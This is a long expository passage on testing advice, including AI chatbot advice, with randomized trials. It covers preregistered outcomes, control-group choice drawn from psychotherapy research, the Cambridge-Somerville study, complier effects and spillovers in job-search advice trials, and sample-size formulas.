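When human experts rate advice by its likely future effects, their ratings are still predictions. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) had people with experience of giving advice compare AI answers with popular Reddit replies. These raters preferred the AI answers, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. The study did not follow anyone who took the advice, so it did not measure outcomes.

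### Choosing the outcome before seeing the results

If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and the advice affects none of them, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Researchers who choose their main outcome afterwards can present that result as the finding. They can prevent this by naming a primary outcome in a public registry before the trial starts.

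The heart trials that Kaplan and Irvin reviewed suggest how much it may matter to choose the primary outcome in advance. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none of which were preregistered, 17 found a significant benefit on their primary outcome. Of the 25 published later, all of which were preregistered, only 2 did. Part of the drop may have come from treatments becoming harder to improve on. But 12 of the 25 preregistered trials had a significant positive result on some other cardiovascular outcome, so without registration nearly half might have been able to report a success.

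Researchers should define an outcome precisely as well as name it. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which is 1 when a treatment makes no difference, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94, so the treatment looked anywhere from very effective to almost useless depending on the definition. As *Outcome pre-specification requires sufficient detail to guard against outcome switching* recommends, researchers should also decide in advance how and when they will measure the outcome. For career advice, they might register average scores on the Satisfaction with Life Scale twelve months after random assignment. If they plan to combine satisfaction with income, they should register the weights too, because otherwise they could later choose weights that make their preferred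 adviser look best.

Registration works only if somebody compares the published results with the plan. *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)* cites a project that made this comparison for 67 trials in leading medical journals. The published articles left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosure.

Zhao and colleagues disclosed their changes. They had planned to compare the first and last surveys but used all the survey waves in their main analysis, and they report that an analysis closer to the plan gave similar estimates. They had also registered loneliness as a separate hypothesis, so they did not correct that result for the number of outcomes they tested. A simple correction for three outcomes would have lowered the significance threshold from 0.05 to about 0.017, and their p-value of 0.028 would have been above it.

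Researchers can still report outcomes they did not plan for, as long as they label them as unplanned. An unexpected benefit needs a new trial to confirm it, but if people who took the advice were losing their homes, the researchers should investigate at once, even if they had not registered housing as an outcome.

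## Choosing what the advice is compared with: lessons from psychotherapy trials

After choosing an outcome, researchers must decide what the control group gets instead of the advice. Suppose people who consult a career chatbot gain 1.0 point on a 0-to-10 well-being scale over six months. The invented figures below show how the chatbot's measured effect depends on the comparison.

| Control group | Its gain | Measured effect of the chatbot | What the difference captures |
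|---|---|---|---|
| No help from the researchers | 0.5 | 0.5 | Everything about using the chatbot |
| Waiting list | 0.3 | 0.7 | The same, plus any harm from being told to wait |
| Conversation without advice | 0.7 | 0.3 | The advice itself |
| Leaflet with the same advice | 0.8 | 0.2 | Tailoring and dialogue |
| Usual sources, including other chatbots | 0.9 | 0.1 | What people gain by switching |
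| Human adviser | 1.1 | −0.1 | The chatbot against a person |

People in the "no help" group can still phone a sister or open ChatGPT, so they rarely go without help altogether. A conversation without advice, like the chats about hobbies in the UK AI Security Institute's trial, gives people the same attention and novelty as a conversation with advice would. If people in that group improve as much as the advised group, the recommendations probably did little.

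A company deciding whether to launch a chatbot should usually compare it with people's usual sources, because those are what its users would give up. That comparison goes out of date as people who once relied on friends and search engines turn to other chatbots. For people with nobody to ask, the first row is more relevant.

Psychotherapy is also help that consists mostly of talk, and researchers have argued for more than seventy years about what to compare it with.

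### People who get better anyway

In 1952 the psychologist Hans Eysenck pooled published reports on more than 7,000 patients with what doctors then called neuroses. About 44% of those in psychoanalysis and 64% of those in other psychotherapy had recovered or improved. He compared them with hospital patients who got little or no therapy and people on disability insurance treated by their family doctors. About 72% of these two comparison groups had improved. Eysenck concluded that nobody had shown that psychotherapy worked.

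His comparison was poor because the patients weren't randomly assigned, the reports used different standards of recovery, and he counted people who quit psychoanalysis early as failures. But therapists could no longer point to recovered patients as proof that therapy worked.

The same problem affects recent studies of chatbots. Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health*, followed 299 American adults with at least moderate depression or anxiety who used a mental health chatbot. After ten weeks, depression had fallen by 0.93 standard deviations and anxiety by 0.79. The study had no control group, so some or all of this improvement might have happened without the chatbot.

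People recruited for their high symptom scores are likely to improve somewhat, because symptoms go up and down and many of them will be having an unusually bad week. Suppose people's scores a few weeks apart correlate at 0.7, and a study's recruits average 1.5 standard deviations above the population mean. Without treatment, their expected average at the second measurement is 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05, a fall of 0.45 standard deviations. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. People who ask for advice when their job or marriage is at its worst will tend to improve for the same reason.

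By 1977, researchers had run enough controlled studies for Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass to answer Eysenck. They converted the results of 375 studies to a common scale and averaged them, an early use of a method Glass had named meta-analysis. On average, treated people ended up 0.68 standard deviations better off than controls, so the typical treated person did better than about 75% of the control group. This is much better evidence than a count of recovered patients, but the average still depends on what each study used as its control.

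### The trouble with waiting lists

Therapy researchers often put the control group on a waiting list, which lets them promise treatment to everybody. In 2014 Toshi Furukawa and colleagues combined trials that treated depression with cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. They estimated that people on waiting lists were less likely to improve than people who simply got no treatment. People who expect help soon may put off helping themselves, and comparing a therapy with them would then make it look better than it is. However, the estimate came largely from comparing different trials, which may have differed in other ways.

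The best-known trial of a generative AI therapist compared it with a waiting list. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot called Therabot or to wait for it.

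After four weeks, depression scores had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among people with depression who used Therabot and 2.6 points among those on a waiting list. Without a control group, the whole 6.1-point drop would have looked like Therabot's effect. Across the three conditions, the advantage over waiting was between about 0.6 and 0.9 standard deviations, at least as large as many results for human therapists.

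The Mental Elf, a website that appraises mental health research, summarizes the reasons the researchers suggested for Therabot's success: it draws on established therapies, is available at any hour, and can hold a natural, personal conversation. People on the waiting list had none of these things, so the trial does not show which of them helped. It also does not show whether Therabot is better than a self-help book or ordinary ChatGPT.

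### Trials with stronger comparisons

Later trials have begun to make these comparisons. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression to a generative AI app called Limbic Care or to a digital workbook. Both taught the same CBT course. Over six weeks, people spent an average of 61 minutes in the app and 16 minutes with the workbook.

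The app group's extra time did not lead to a detectably greater improvement in symptoms, although judging by engagement would have made the app look clearly better. Anxiety fell by 2.5 points in the app group and 3.1 in the workbook group, and depression fell by 2.7 points in both. The confidence intervals allow for an app advantage over six weeks of up to about 0.4 points on the 21-point anxiety scale and about 0.9 on the 27-point depression scale.

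The trial had no untreated group, though, so it cannot show whether both treatments worked or neither did. McFadyen and colleagues argue that they probably worked, because people who spent more time on either one improved faster. But people who were already recovering may have found it easier to keep going. App users who chose the guided sessions also improved more in daily functioning than active workbook users, but this comparison has the same problem because nobody assigned those sessions at random.

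A trial can avoid this gap by including a third group. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a purpose-built therapy chatbot with ordinary ChatGPT and with no intervention in 147 adults. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had improved more than the untreated group on one depression scale, by 0.47 standard deviations for the therapy chatbot and 0.44 for ChatGPT. Neither chatbot group improved clearly more than the untreated group on a second depression scale, anxiety or well-being.

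The therapy chatbot did not significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. With only 44 people in one group and 60 in the other, a moderate difference could have gone undetected. Still, a company that tested the therapy chatbot only against no intervention would have found a benefit it could advertise, without learning that a general chatbot might work as well.

Reviews that average over trials can hide these distinctions. *The Effectiveness of AI Chatbots in Alleviating Mental Distress* found that chatbots reduced depression among adolescents and young adults by 0.43 standard deviations across 17 comparisons, but the control groups varied, so this figure averages effects measured against different alternatives. The estimate for generative chatbots alone was too uncertain to be statistically significant. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and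 depression* found that these chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten studies and had almost no effect on anxiety across eight.

### Who builds the comparison

The people running a trial often want one treatment to do better than the other. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* describes Therabot as the trial leaders' own software. Limbic, the company behind Limbic Care, largely ran its own trial and wrote the workbook its product was compared with. Psychotherapy researchers call this preference "allegiance" and have tried to measure how much it affects results.

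Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015), in *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, examined 240 trials from 30 meta-analyses. They classed a trial as allegiant if, for example, one of its authors had developed the therapy. On average, the odds ratio favoring the therapy was 1.31 times as large in allegiant trials as in the others. So if independent researchers found that a therapy doubled the odds of recovery, allegiant researchers would typically find that it multiplied them by about 2.6.

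The ratio rose to 2.39 when an author had both developed the therapy and trained or supervised the therapists. It was close to 1 for CBT and for trials that checked whether therapists delivered the treatment as planned. These subgroup estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that allegiance does not always distort results.

Researchers might also prefer a therapy because earlier trials showed that it works, in which case their allegiance would result from the evidence instead of biasing it. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* cites an analysis by Munder and colleagues of 79 head-to-head comparisons, which suggests that this is not the whole explanation. Allegiance was more strongly associated with the results when a study's methods were weak, and there would be no obvious reason for this if researchers simply preferred better therapies.

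Researchers who are enthusiastic about one treatment may design the comparison treatment badly or deliver it halfheartedly, which can affect the results. Psychotherapy researchers call some comparisons "intent-to-fail" because nobody expected them to help. A chatbot company could set up such a comparison by testing its product against a dull leaflet. Limbic's result is more convincing than a win for its app would have been, because the company had every reason to want a win.

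*Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy* describes a remedy in which each treatment's supporters plan and supervise their own side of the trial. In a chatbot trial, this could mean asking a debt charity or careers service to write the best leaflet it can.

### Why rival therapies often perform alike

When researchers compare serious therapies with each other, they often find little difference. Psychologists call this the Dodo Bird Verdict, after the character in *Alice in Wonderland* who declares that everybody has won and all must have prizes. The verdict remains contested. For depression, *Comparing Bona Fide Psychotherapies of Depression in Adults with Two Meta-Analytical Approaches* cites some meta-analyses that favor cognitive therapy, others that favor interpersonal therapy and others that find no difference.

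One explanation is that therapies work mainly through what they have in common, such as a good relationship with the therapist, a convincing account of what is wrong and the hope of getting better. If so, it matters little whether a therapist teaches a client to question gloomy thoughts or to repair a friendship. But *Factorial Designs Help to Understand How Psychological Therapy Works* points out that two therapies could work equally well through different mechanisms, so equal results do not show that this explanation is right.

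A factorial trial varies the ingredients separately. In a trial of career advice, researchers could randomly decide whether each of 400 people gets specific recommendations and, separately, whether the chatbot is warm or matter-of-fact. This would create four groups of 100. The researchers could compare the 200 people who got recommendations with the 200 who did not, then regroup the same 400 people by the chatbot's tone to estimate the effect of warmth. They could also test whether recommendations help more when they come from a warm chatbot.

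If the benefit came entirely from warmth, the company might still have a useful product, but it could not claim to give good career advice. In that case, people might feel better for a while after following a bad recommendation.

### Patients who get worse

Some people get worse during therapy, but without a control group nobody can tell whether therapy is responsible. *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents* pooled 38 studies and found that about 6% of young people in therapy got substantially worse, compared with 13% of controls. A clinic that saw 6% of its patients get worse, and had no control group, might suspect that it was harming them. The comparison suggests that therapy prevented more deterioration than it caused, although it could still have harmed some of those who got worse.

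Therapists are also bad at predicting which patients will get worse. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which clinicians predicted that 3 of 550 patients would get worse, but 40 had by the end of therapy.

Many clinics therefore use routine outcome monitoring, in which patients fill in a short questionnaire at or between sessions and the therapist sees the scores. More advanced systems compare each patient's scores with the usual progress of similar past patients. If a patient is doing much worse than expected, the system alerts the therapist and may suggest checking for problems such as low motivation or a poor working relationship with the therapist.

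In the most comprehensive meta-analysis that de Jong and colleagues review, which covers 58 studies, giving therapists this feedback reduced symptoms by an extra 0.15 standard deviations and made patients somewhat less likely to drop out. The reduction in symptoms was only slightly larger, at 0.17, for patients who were not progressing as expected. In many of the studies, the questionnaire that therapists saw was also the main outcome, so patients who knew their therapist would see their answers may have reported more improvement than they felt.

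Some earlier figures show larger effects. *Negative effects in psychotherapy* cites evidence that monitoring cut deterioration from 23.2% to 15.2%, and that adding problem-solving tools for the therapist lowered it to 8.5%. The starting rate is far above the 8% that *A mixed-method investigation of patient monitoring and enhanced feedback in routine practice* reports for routine care, so these figures probably describe patients who were already doing badly.

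A chatbot could similarly ask users how they are doing a few weeks after giving them advice, and refer them to a person if they are struggling. An alert that someone is struggling needs to come with guidance on what to do next, because de Jong and colleagues report that warnings without it can demoralize therapists.

### The Cambridge-Somerville boys

This kind of monitoring can only detect harm that appears before follow-up ends. In a study of counseling for boys, the apparent harm took about thirty years to emerge.

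Richard Cabot, a Harvard physician, founded the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study in 1935 to test whether a steady adult friend could keep boys out of crime. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2019) report in *Association of a Crime Prevention Program for Boys With Mortality* that staff recruited boys aged 5 to 13 from working-class parts of two Massachusetts cities, including similar numbers of "average" and "difficult" boys. Psychologists matched 650 boys into pairs using 142 characteristics, from physical health to their fathers' occupations. A coin toss then decided which boy in each pair got a counselor.

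The program ran from 1939 to 1945. Counselors visited about twice a month, and boys stayed for an average of five and a half years. The counselors tutored them, took them on trips, encouraged them to go to church and summer camp, and advised their families. The control boys got no special services. In 1942 wartime shortages led staff to drop 72 of the pairs, leaving 253.

Researchers found no effect on crime in follow-ups in 1948 and 1956. Joan McCord, a criminologist who had worked on the second follow-up, began another in the 1970s, when the men were in their forties. Her team searched telephone books and official records across the country. Freakonomics Radio's *When Helping Hurts* describes one man whose family said he had died in a car accident in Canada. McCord wanted documentary proof, and her assistant eventually found the man living in Cambridge and interviewed him in a bar. By 1979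 the team had found records for 494 of the 506 participants.

Compared with the control group, the counseled men were more likely to have committed at least two crimes, to show signs of alcoholism or mental illness, and to have died before 35. They also had less prestigious jobs and more high blood pressure or heart trouble. McCord was so surprised that she restarted the analysis from scratch. The interviews alone would have made the program look like a success, because many of the men remembered their counselors fondly and some said they would have gone to prison without them.

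McCord later suggested that boys at summer camp may have encouraged each other's bad behavior by bragging about it. About a quarter of the counseled boys had gone to camp, according to McCord's *A Thirty-Year Follow-up of Treatment Effects* (1978). Her son told Freakonomics Radio that boys who spent longer in the program seemed to do worse, but counselors may have stayed longer with the boys who had more problems.

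The program may not have caused the harm. Welsh, Zane and colleagues (2022), in *Cohort Profile*, note that the counseled boys had started out slightly worse off on 19 of 20 characteristics. Of the original 650 boys, 48 did not get their own random assignment, mostly because staff kept brothers together. McCord also examined many outcomes, decades before researchers began registering a primary one in advance.

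When Welsh and colleagues checked again about 72 years after the program ended, 446 of the men had died. The counseled men were 1.05 times as likely to have died as the controls (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.11). For death before 40, the ratio was 1.15 (0.55 to 2.43), so the data fit either a large benefit or a large harm. The study leaves it uncertain whether counseling hurt the boys, but none of the follow-ups found the benefits that the men remembered.

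### Advice without a diagnosis

Trials of general advice face the same problems of natural recovery, weak comparisons and allegiance, and researchers can use the same remedies. But therapy trials have the advantage of recruiting people with similar problems. McFadyen and colleagues admitted only people who scored above a cutoff for anxiety or depression, and everyone could agree that the scores should fall.

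People who ask whether to leave their jobs have no such common problem. Leaving is right for only some of them, so the number who resign doesn't measure the quality of the advice. Researchers can measure life satisfaction instead, but it depends on much more than work and will probably respond less to career advice than an anxiety score does to anxiety treatment. An alert for users who are doing worse than expected would also be hard to build, because nobody knows how satisfaction usually develops after a career change.

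Advice on narrower questions is easier to test. If researchers recruit only people with credit card debt, they can track what each person owes, and a debt charity's standard guide is a fair comparison. No standard guide exists for a woman deciding whether to leave her husband. Her realistic alternative may be talking to a friend, and friends' advice varies much more than the advice in workbooks.

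Therapy also gives people time to change course. A therapist who sees a patient's symptom scores rising can try something else the next week, but a man who resigned on a chatbot's advice may not be able to get his old job back.

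## Assigning advice at random when people may ignore it or affect others

Researchers can randomly choose who gets advice, but they cannot make anyone follow it. They also cannot stop an advised job seeker from taking a job that someone in the control group would have gotten. Economists testing automated job-search advice have faced both problems, and their methods would also work for chatbots.

### What researchers can randomize

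The simplest design randomizes access. A company with a new career tool can switch it on for a random half of its users. If the tool is already open to everyone, researchers can instead randomize encouragement by sending half the people an invitation or a reminder. Levitt's coin was an encouragement of this kind, because people were free to ignore it. Researchers can also randomize the content of the advice, giving users of the same tool different recommendations.

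Sometimes it is better to randomize whole groups, an approach called a cluster design. A farmer who gets advice about when to plant will probably pass it on to the neighbors. If some of those neighbors are in the control group, they will benefit too, and the trial will understate the effect of the advice. Assigning whole villages largely avoids this. Cluster designs also suit advice delivered by staff, since a caseworker may find it hard to use a new script with one client but not with the next. *The Impact of Job Search Requirements and the Salience of Monitoring* (Breda, 2026) describes a French trial that randomizes entire employment agencies, with different instructions for the caseworkers in each group. But people in the same village or office tend to have similar outcomes, so these trials need more participants.

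### The effect of the offer and the effect on compliers

Suppose researchers invite a random half of a large group of unemployed people to try a career tool. Six months later, 51% of the invited people have jobs, compared with 50% of the others. This 1-percentage-point difference is the effect of the offer, called the intention-to-treat effect. It compares everyone invited with everyone not invited, whether or not they used the tool. If the researchers dropped the people who ignored the invitation, they would be comparing unusually keen job seekers with ordinary ones, which would bring back selection bias.

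Now suppose that 25% of the invited people used the tool, and that 5% of the others found it on their own. The invitation raised uptake by 20 points. If it affected people only by getting them to use the tool, the whole gain in employment must have come from that 20%. Researchers can therefore calculate the average effect on these people, called compliers:

effect on compliers = difference in outcomes ÷ difference in uptake = 0.01 ÷ 0.20 = 0.05.

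Using the tool raised the compliers' employment by 5 percentage points. The table shows why the division works.

| | Share of people | Use the tool if invited | Use it if not invited | Gain from the invitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it anyway | 5% | Yes | Yes | 0 |
| Compliers | 20% | Yes | No | 5 points |
| Would never use it | 75% | No | No | 0 |

The average effect of the offer over everyone is 0.20 × 5 = 1 point. Researchers can work out how many compliers there are but not who they are, because an invited person who uses the tool might have found it without the invitation.

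An employment agency deciding whether to send out invitations needs the 1-point figure, because many people will ignore its emails too. Someone deciding whether to use the tool will care more about the 5-point figure. But that figure is an average for people whom an email could persuade to use the tool, and it may not apply to those who sought it out themselves or those who refused to use it.

### What the calculation assumes

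The most important assumption is that the offer affects outcomes only by getting people to use the tool. Suppose the offer email also reminds people to look for work, and this reminder alone raises employment by half a point among everyone who gets it. Then only the other half-point comes from the tool, and its true effect on compliers is 0.005 ÷ 0.20, or 2.5 points, but the formula would still give 5. Because researchers divide by uptake, even a small side effect of the offer can badly distort the estimate.

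The invitation also has to change uptake by a reasonable amount. If it raised uptake by only 1 percentage point, a chance difference of 0.2 points in employment would appear as an effect of 20 points. The formula also assumes that the invitation discourages nobody from using a tool they would otherwise have used, and that one person's invitation does not affect anyone else's outcome. The second assumption may well be false for job seekers, because they compete with each other.

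### Bob Emploi

The largest of these trials tested Bob Emploi, a website that the nonprofit Bayes Impact launched in France in 2016. The nonprofit's chief executive said the site could lower the unemployment rate by up to 10%. Users entered details such as their education and the job they wanted. The site, which had no job listings, scored their chances of finding work, suggested steps such as looking in a related occupation or a nearby town, and sent them reminders and encouragement.

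Anyone in France could use the site, so *Can a Website Bring Unemployment Down?* (Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues, 2022) randomized who was encouraged to use it. The study covered 212,277 job seekers at 254 local employment agencies and encouraged 56.3% of them. The agencies invited this group to a 90-minute information session, and three emails urged them to open an account.

The sessions may have violated the assumption that the offer works only through use, because people who attended also met a caseworker and heard about other services. Ben Dhia and colleagues therefore counted anyone who attended a session or opened an account as having taken up the offer. By this definition, uptake was 27.2% in the encouraged group and 0.2% in the control group, a gap of 27 percentage points.

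The encouragement had almost no effect on employment. In the control group, 59.1% had worked at some point within 18 months, and the offer raised that share by an estimated 0.02 percentage points. Dividing by uptake gives an effect of 0.08 points for compliers. The 95% confidence interval rules out an effect above about 0.4 points for the offer, or about 1.6 points for compliers. The encouraged group did not spend detectably less time unemployed or report greater well-being, and the researchers found no benefit in any age or education group.

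However, people could attend a session without using the site, and only 13.2% of the encouraged group opened an account. If the sessions had no effect of their own, we should divide by the 13-point gap in accounts instead. The estimated effect is still only about 0.2 points, but the data are consistent with a gain of up to about 3.4 points. Some people who opened an account may not have followed the advice, so the effect on those who did could be larger still.

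People took some of the advice. The encouraged group was 1.7 percentage points more likely to ask friends and family for help with their search and 1.0 point more likely to follow up on applications. But they did not spend more time searching, send more applications through the agency's job board or apply for a wider range of jobs. The site's score of their chances did not detectably reduce overoptimism either. In the control group, 69.3% of the people surveyed took longer to find work than they had expected, and the encouraged group's figure was not detectably lower.

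### Suggesting other occupations

Other researchers have tested narrower advice, suggesting occupations that people may not have considered. In an early British trial with about 300 job seekers, such suggestions led to more interviews, but the trial was too small to show whether they led to more jobs.

Belot, Kircher and Muller (2022), in *Do the Long-Term Unemployed Benefit from Automated Occupational Advice*, followed up with a trial among people who had been out of work for more than five years on average. More than half had a disability. The trial used a job-search website run by a company that helps unemployed people on behalf of the British government. When someone in the advised group chose an occupation to search for, the site suggested up to ten more and included them in the search unless the user removed them. The suggestions were based on moves that other workers had made or on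 similar skills. The site also listed 18 occupations that require no qualifications.

Just 57% of the 1,394 participants ever searched on the site. Belot and colleagues analyzed only these 800 or so people, rather than dividing the effect by uptake. Analyzing only searchers would normally cause selection bias, but the site looked the same to both groups until they started a search. Assignment therefore could not have influenced who searched, so the advised and control searchers should still have been comparable.

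Among searchers, the advice raised the share who found a job lasting at least six months by up to about 5 percentage points, compared with 16% in the control group after ten months. It also raised the share who reached an earnings threshold by about 3 percentage points. These results were significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%, and among all participants they were significant at neither level. The gains came entirely from people who had been unemployed for more than 18 months. This evidence is promising but fairly weak, although Belot, Kircher and Muller (2026) still describe the effects as positive and large in the journal version of the paper.

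A much larger Dutch trial tested similar advice by email. *Advising Job Seekers in Occupations with Poor Prospects* (Belot, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) studied 30,129 people looking for work in 21 occupations with few vacancies, such as taxi driving and graphic design. The public employment service emailed about two-thirds of them. The emails warned them that prospects in their occupation were poor, and listed other occupations that people like them had moved into and the chances of finding work in each.

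After 18 months, 55.9% of the control group had jobs. Employment in the advised group was 2.9 points higher, a relative increase of 5.2%. Hours worked were 6.0% higher and earnings 6.4% higher. These are effects of the offer, since they include people who never read the emails. About 79% of the people the service emailed opened at least one message. An unopened email probably does nothing, so the assumption that the offer works only through use is more plausible here than for Bob Emploi's sessions. If people in the main analysis were as likely to open the emails as everyone else, the effect on employment for those who did was about 3.7 points.

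These gains apply to only 10,738 of the participants. The main analysis leaves out people whose occupations were suffering temporarily because of Covid, and people who already had some paid work. The researchers had preregistered the split by type of occupation. They excluded people with some work mainly because the advised and control groups had worked different hours before the first email, which is a sensible reason. But the advice had no significant effect in the groups they left out, so it would be a mistake to expect gains of 5% to 6% for job seekers in general.

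### When advised people compete with everyone else

In all these trials, people in the control group were looking for work too. Suppose a town has 200 job seekers and jobs for 100 of them. Without advice, two random groups of 100 would each fill about 50 of the jobs. Researchers advise one group, and its members get 55 jobs while the control group gets 45.

The advice raised the advised group's employment by 5 points and lowered the control group's by the same amount, so total employment did not change. Researchers running a simple trial would estimate a 10-point gain, because comparing the two groups counts the same five jobs twice, once as a gain for the advised group and once as a loss for the control group. If the five jobs had come from people outside the trial, the researchers would have measured the benefit to the advised group correctly but missed the harm to others.

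People who follow the same advice can also reduce each other's chances of success. If a chatbot tells one bookkeeper to apply for payroll jobs, that bookkeeper may face little competition, but if it tells every bookkeeper in the city, they will compete for the same openings. A small trial would then overstate how well the advice would work if everyone got it. Advice about a sore back doesn't have this problem, because one person's recovery doesn't make anyone else's less likely.

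To measure these spillovers, researchers can randomize in two stages. They first randomly assign each region a small or large share of people to advise, then randomly choose who gets advice within each region. If advised people take jobs from others, the control group will do worse in regions where more people get advice. In the invented town, 45% of the control group found work, whereas 50% would have in a similar town without any advice. If advised people take jobs from each other, they will also do worse in regions where more people get advice.

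### The Danish trial

Altmann, Glenny and colleagues (2023), in *The Direct and Indirect Effects of Online Job Search Advice*, used this design with 92,098 people receiving unemployment benefits in Denmark. They randomly assigned the country's 98 municipalities to three groups. They gave advice to no job seekers in 10 municipalities, about 60% in 44, and about 90% in the other 44.

The advice appeared on a government website that all recipients had to visit every week, so nearly everyone in the advised groups should have had a chance to see it. Some people saw suggestions for other occupations, some saw the number of nearby vacancies in the occupations they had already chosen, and some saw both. The control group saw general information about the website.

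People often look for work in the next town, so Altmann and colleagues calculated the share of job seekers who were advised across each municipality and those bordering it. The table compares advised people with control-group members in areas with a similar share. The figures show how many extra hours advised people worked over the following year, when the average participant worked about 779 hours.

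| Share of local job seekers advised | Other occupations | Vacancy numbers | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50% | +76 | +73 | +52 |
| 50% to 75% | +3 | +20 | +4 |
| Over 75% | −13 | −6 | −10 |

In areas where few people got advice, either kind alone raised recipients' working hours by more than 9% and their earnings by about 8.5%, but in areas where most people got it, recipients did no better than the control group. A simple comparison across the whole country would have hidden this difference, because after a year it showed a gain of about 2% from vacancy numbers and no significant gain from the other two versions.

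The advised job seekers did not seem to take jobs from the control group. If anything, control-group members earned slightly more where more people got advice, perhaps because others had stopped applying for the same jobs. The advice instead harmed other advised people. People with similar profiles got similar suggestions, and application records suggest that they ended up competing for the same openings in areas with many advised people. Altmann and colleagues note that some traditional job-search programs have harmed people outside them, so who is harmed may depend on the program.

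The pattern of shrinking benefits is more believable than the exact size of the effect, and the gains may have been smaller than 9%. Every municipality with advice had at least 60% of its job seekers advised, so an advised person could be in the lowest band only by living near one of the 10 municipalities without advice. The largest effects therefore rest on a small part of the country, although job seekers there had done no better than others in the year before the trial. Behavior also changed little. In the first four weeks, suggesting other occupations raised their share of applications by only 0.6 percentage points, from 26.5%. The Dutch paper cites a 2022 version of the Danish study as finding gains of 4% to 4.5%, about half as large.

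The Dutch trial did not vary the share of people who were advised, so Belot and colleagues used a model of the job market to estimate spillovers. In the model, other people lose about a third of a job for every extra job the advised group gains, leaving two-thirds of the gain in employment. Most of those who lose out were already searching in the recommended occupations. Crowding matters less in the model because the recommended occupations had more than ten times as many vacancies per job seeker as the ones people were leaving. This is plausible, but it is a model's prediction, whereas the Danish researchers observed what happened when they advised more people.

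### Why the trials disagree

Low uptake does not fully explain why Bob Emploi failed to raise employment, because the estimated effect on compliers is still close to zero after dividing by uptake to adjust for it. But the estimates are uncertain enough that the French and Dutch trials may conflict less than their headline results suggest. The trials also measured different outcomes. The French figure counts anyone who worked at any point within 18 months, while the Dutch figure counts people with earnings in the eighteenth month.

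The trials also enrolled different people. Several found the largest benefits among people who had been unemployed for a long time. In the Dutch trial, for example, people who had been out of work for at least 24 weeks benefited sooner and more than the others. Such people may be more willing to try something new. The French trial included only people who had been unemployed for a year or less and whom caseworkers considered able to search on their own. But more than half of them had been out of work for over six months, so this difference cannot be the whole explanation.

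The content of the advice probably matters more. Ben Dhia, Crépon and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Digital Job Search Coach Reduce Unemployment?*, suggest that platforms like Bob Emploi may need to combine coaching with specific job recommendations. In the British trial the suggestions went straight into people's searches, and in the Danish trial people could click through from a suggested occupation to its vacancies. But the Dutch emails did not list vacancies, so linking advice to openings can't be essential. The emails did give people information they lacked, since before the trial their beliefs about their chances in other occupations had little to do with the number of vacancies.

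Advice can also help job seekers without making them search more widely. In Denmark, suggesting other occupations led people to broaden their search, while showing vacancy numbers led people to concentrate on the occupations they had already chosen. Both groups gained about equally where few people got advice. Altmann and colleagues also cite a study in which requiring people to search more broadly may have made them less likely to find work. Both kinds of Danish advice did, however, shift applications toward occupations that had more vacancies per job seeker when the trial began. The Dutch emails encouraged the same shift, while Bob Emploi did not detectably change where people applied.

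This explanation comes from comparing trials in different countries, and nobody has randomly assigned the same job seekers to Bob Emploi or the Dutch emails. But if it is right, it also explains why the Danish gains disappeared when most people got the advice, because advice that works by sending people where there is less competition becomes less useful as more people follow it.

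## Working out how many people a trial needs

The French trial of Bob Emploi enrolled 212,277 job seekers, while the trial comparing a therapy chatbot with ChatGPT had 147 participants. The number of people a trial needs depends mostly on the size of the effect researchers want to detect, and advice tends to have small effects. The calculations below use a two-sided test, which can detect harm as well as benefit, with the conventional 80% power and 5% significance threshold.

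### The two formulas

The standard error measures how far a trial's estimate typically falls from the true effect by chance. An estimate is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect were exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of trials would produce an estimate too small to be significant. For 80% of trials to produce a significant estimate, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total.

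Standard errors shrink as groups grow, so we can work out how many people it takes to reach 2.80. For a yes-or-no outcome, such as having a job, Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give this formula:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

Here n is the number of people in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the control and advised groups that researchers expect to have the outcome.

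For an average, such as a well-being score, the formula is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the scores and Δ is the difference between the two groups' averages. Both formulas divide by the square of the effect, so halving the effect quadruples the sample, as Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018) point out in *Statistical primer*.

### Three examples

Suppose 2.0% of people with a chronic illness have a medical emergency in a given year, and researchers want to know whether a health chatbot can lower this to 1.5%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0148) / 0.005², or about 10,800 people per group. Even in a trial this big, the result would depend on few people, with about 216 emergencies expected in the group without the chatbot and 162 in the group with it. A trial of an AI tool in Kenyan clinics had the same difficulty with rare bad outcomes.

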